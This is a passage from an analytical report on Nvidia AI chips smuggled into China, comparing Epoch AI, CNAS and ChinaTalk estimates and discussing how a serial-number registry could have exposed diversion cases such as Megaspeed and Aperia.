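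The reported buyer of the servers was a Singaporean company, but the filings place them with a Chinese one. If both are right, the servers changed hands, but Bloomberg couldn't establish how Longteng got them or whether Huang was involved. The evidence for the purchase is also weaker than in the case of the Shanghai rack, where the maker publicly confirmed the match. Dell could presumably check for a match by comparing its shipping files with any serial numbers in the Chinese filings.

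Whether anyone broke the rules depends partly on whether the servers entered China before the October 2023 ban on H800s.

Aperia may have chosen the H800 because it had Chinese users in mind from the start. Nvidia designed the chip for China, and a company in Singapore could have bought the better H100 without a license. But Aperia could also have bought leftover H800s at a discount after Nvidia lost the right to sell them in China. A dated invoice showing the price would help distinguish these explanations.

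Aperia's chief executive is separately accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald. The transfer to Longteng may or may not be part of that case.

### How soon a registry would have shown the gaps

| Case | Who found it | Delay before it became public | What a registry could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai rack | Bloomberg, then Gigabyte | About a year after shipment | The Malaysian owner's name, immediately |
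| Credit registry | Reuters | 7 to 30 months after the financing; import dates unknown | Nothing, unless the filings have serial numbers |
| Megaspeed | Bloomberg; US officials were already investigating | About seven months after most of the purchases | A list of the missing chips after the first site visits |
| Keelung | Taiwanese prosecutors | Less than 18 months, since Nvidia announced the B300 in March 2025 | The last registered owner of each server |
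| Aperia | Bloomberg | Unknown | Little, if the sale came before the registry |

The Megaspeed case is probably the best argument for a registry. If each of the 136,000 chips had been listed with a serial number and a building, the 2025 site visits would have produced a list of the chips inspectors hadn't seen. Nvidia's staff could then have looked for those chips in the warehouses. Instead, a year later, outsiders were still comparing two round numbers and guessing why they differed.

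A registry would have helped less with the Shanghai rack. Gigabyte took three days to announce that the rack had gone to a Malaysian customer, which it didn't name. A registry lookup could have given BIS the customer's name in minutes, but nobody would have looked up the number before it appeared in the loan documents in November 2026. Random inspections probably wouldn't have found the gap either. With 4 million chips on the list, 1,840 random checks would have had only about a 3% chance of including one of the rack's 72 chips. Asking the Malaysian customer for a signed response from every chip each quarter could have exposed the gap within months, if the customer had to prove where the chips were.

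Smugglers wouldn't report their own transfers, so a registry would normally list the last reported owner. Investigators would still know which company to question first. In the Super Micro case, that would have been the alleged front company.

Three of the five cases depend on documents that Chinese companies filed to get financing or for other official purposes. A company that paid cash for smuggled servers might not appear in such filings. C4ADS had a similar limit, since it could find only shipments whose papers named the chips. Borrowers may also become more careful now that reporters are reading the filings. BIS could copy the existing filings while they are still available, search them for serial numbers, and ask the server makers where each machine was supposed to be.

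## How many chips are missing in total

Researchers could estimate the total by subtracting the chips they can locate from the chips that companies have made. They could also add up the known cases and scale up the result to account for smugglers who have never attracted attention.

### Scaling up from known cases

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate based on known cases. It covers 12 public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips. Many of these are faster than an H100, so together they have the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, which together make up almost 90% of the total. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s.

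This sum could be too high, because courts haven't decided most of the cases and some of the chips may never have reached China. If Megaspeed's missing chips are all in warehouses, the sum falls to 171,000. The researchers therefore assume that China received anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, and from half to all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. They also lower the overall estimate to allow for false or exaggerated reports, treating about 80% of the reporting as accurate.

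The sum could also be too low, because a lot of smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI's median assumption is that journalists and authorities have detected about 25% of it. The report's main text gives a 90% range of 10–80% for this rate, though a note gives 10–60%. Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

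The detection rate affects the answer more than anything else:

*total smuggled = known chips that really reached China ÷ detection rate*

A median of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25% imply that about 130,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents really reached China. This is only approximate, because medians don't divide exactly. The table shows the total for that number and for the full 282,000:

| Detection rate | Total if 130,000 reached China | Total if 282,000 reached China |
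|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 33% | 390,000 | 850,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

The estimated total of missing chips varies eightfold across the range of detection rates, while treating every allegation as true only about doubles it.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its assumption on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That seems right, but applying a single rate assumes that a $2.5 billion scheme is as easy to detect as a student with six chips. Two cases also account for much of the known total, and one more undiscovered scheme of Megaspeed's size would add over 100,000 H100-equivalents.

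### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI separately estimated the total by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. The model assumes 38 to 150 vendors that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. The researchers think about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. A few very large vendors would raise it much further. The Financial Times reported that one company sold chips worth almost $400 million in about three months of 2025.

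The sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock, and a chip that one broker sells to another could be counted twice. The median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median in actual chips is about 466,000.

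The combined range is probably too narrow. Averaging random results from the two methods tends to cancel out extreme values, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. But both methods use some of the same cases, and one may be wrong. If each simulated result came from one method or the other instead of an average, the range would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The researchers also consider it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, although their model leaves about a 5% chance that it is below 290,000.

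### How the other estimates compare

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Its model covers small batches that shell companies buy from resellers and bulk purchases by front companies. The authors also searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. These listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the authors call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

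ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from the CNAS figure and adds its own simulation for 2025. The table sets the medians beside Epoch AI's, with 90% ranges in parentheses. The figures come from Epoch AI's comparison, which reran or converted some of the others' numbers:

| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
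| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models, with Blackwells making up about half of the chips in 2025. ChinaTalk's total also counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as an H100. CNAS assumed that about a third of these were A100s, which are much slower. If so, the 140,000 chips would be equivalent to only about 103,000 H100s, and ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 415,000.

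The agreement among the three estimates isn't strong evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's number for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS. All three also rely on whatever information has become public. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, although no additional chips had been smuggled.

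Still, smuggling seems to have grown much faster than experts expected. In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers who made a serious effort could get thousands to tens of thousands of chips into China each year. The most extreme simulations reached hundreds of thousands, or about 4% of world production in 2025. The 2025 medians are in that range.

### Trade data from later in 2026

As of mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its research, includes a new comparison of customs data but no revised total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The researchers consider the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

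At $40,000 per chip, a $3.2 billion gap would be about 80,000 chips, around a sixth of the estimated total. Importers may plausibly have declared these servers in China even if the exporters hid them in Malaysia, since selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China. But some of the servers may be ordinary, and part of the gap may come from the usual differences in how countries record origin and destination. Adding the 80,000 chips to the total would also be a mistake, because many could be the same chips that Super Micro's customer or other known buyers allegedly diverted.

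An Epoch AI database released in October uses customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022. China's estimated share is about 10%, including chips it makes itself but not undeclared servers.

### Why subtraction doesn't work

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million. To find a loss of that size by subtraction, researchers would need to know both how many chips companies have made and how many their owners still have. Even if the count of chips still held were perfect, reliably detecting a 3% loss would require a standard error of about 1% in the production count.

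Public estimates of production are much less precise. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the median to about 1.5 times the median, which corresponds to a standard error of about 25%. The standard error for the world total should be smaller, because errors in the estimates for different chips partly cancel, but it is very unlikely to be as small as 1%.

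The main problem is that Nvidia publishes its revenue regularly but its chip counts only occasionally. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from H100 and H200 chips through October 2025, excluding China. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000. The difference of 800,000 chips is larger than the estimated number smuggled.

Jensen Huang has given figures that provide a rare test of the model. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells outside China:

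| Chips shipped through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Huang's figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Total | 6.84 million | 7 million |

The model's total chip count is close only because one error offsets the other. The 460,000 Blackwells it missed have the computing power of about 1.15 million H100s, far more than the estimated loss to smuggling. Huang's figures are also too round to be conclusive. If "4 million" means anything from 3.5 to 4.5 million, the figure could be off by 500,000 chips from rounding alone.

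Ordinary bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total.

The records of who owns the chips have bigger gaps. According to Epoch AI, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to companies for which there is no comprehensive breakdown. This is about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, seven times the estimated amount smuggled. The researchers have since added smuggled chips to their ownership data as a separate category, but the figure comes from their own smuggling estimate, so the data can't be used to confirm that estimate.

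A company's chips are easier to count when it publishes more information. CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, has disclosed its number of chips and the power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 507,000 to 534,000. That is very precise for an outside estimate, but the range spans 27,000 chips even for a single company that discloses this much.

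Chips can also be absent from the ownership figures without being missing. Nvidia had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and servers can take weeks or months to get from the assembler to a working data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't count this inventory or adjust for these delays. The sales estimates also don't subtract retired chips, so comparing those estimates with a physical count would make scrapped chips look missing.

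Epoch AI has also estimated how much of the world's high-bandwidth memory goes into known AI chips. For the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the supply was unaccounted for. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory ahead of new export controls, which may explain some of the gap. But a gap this large can't show whether 3% of the finished chips have disappeared.

### What serial numbers would add

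With a registry, inspectors could estimate how many chips are missing by checking a random sample. If 3% of the registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked 1,000 would find about 30 missing and could put the true share at roughly 2% to 4%. That is narrower than Epoch AI's range, which is equivalent to about 1.3% to 7.3%. The inspectors would still have to resolve ordinary record errors, but they would no longer have to guess what share of smugglers had been caught.

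### Nvidia's view of the scale

Nvidia long disputed that chip diversion was a problem. *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Huang told Congress in March 2025 there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. He said much the same at a trade show two months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. That month Nvidia also dismissed stories of smugglers hiding electronics in fake baby bumps or among live lobsters as "tall tales," although customs authorities had released photographs and documents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

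An Israeli security firm, Lava, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. By October 2026 Nvidia was calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava's finding doesn't help much in judging whether the total is large or small, because 32 chips would fill only four typical servers and the firm couldn't tell where the chips were.

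On December 1, 2026, Huang agreed under oath that smugglers had diverted some chips to China. Two days later he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his prepared remarks, which appear in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia didn't knowingly sell chips to companies that diverted them, which could be true however many chips are missing.

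Nvidia doesn't seem to have published its own estimate. It mainly argues that smuggled chips aren't much use. In June 2026 Huang told shareholders that data centers full of them were unworkable, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia says it doesn't service or support such chips. ChinaTalk agrees that it is unclear how well they work in large clusters, or how easily other engineers can repair them.

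However, buyers in China have paid well above the usual price for these supposedly unworkable machines. CNAS cites a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip, when H100 servers generally cost about $35,000 per chip. A company that pays over 40% extra presumably expects to be able to use the servers.

Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's supply of AI chips, and by that measure Nvidia's "drop in the bucket" is a fair description. But 660,000 H100-equivalents would also be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and more than the 400,000 or so that Chinese companies have bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022.
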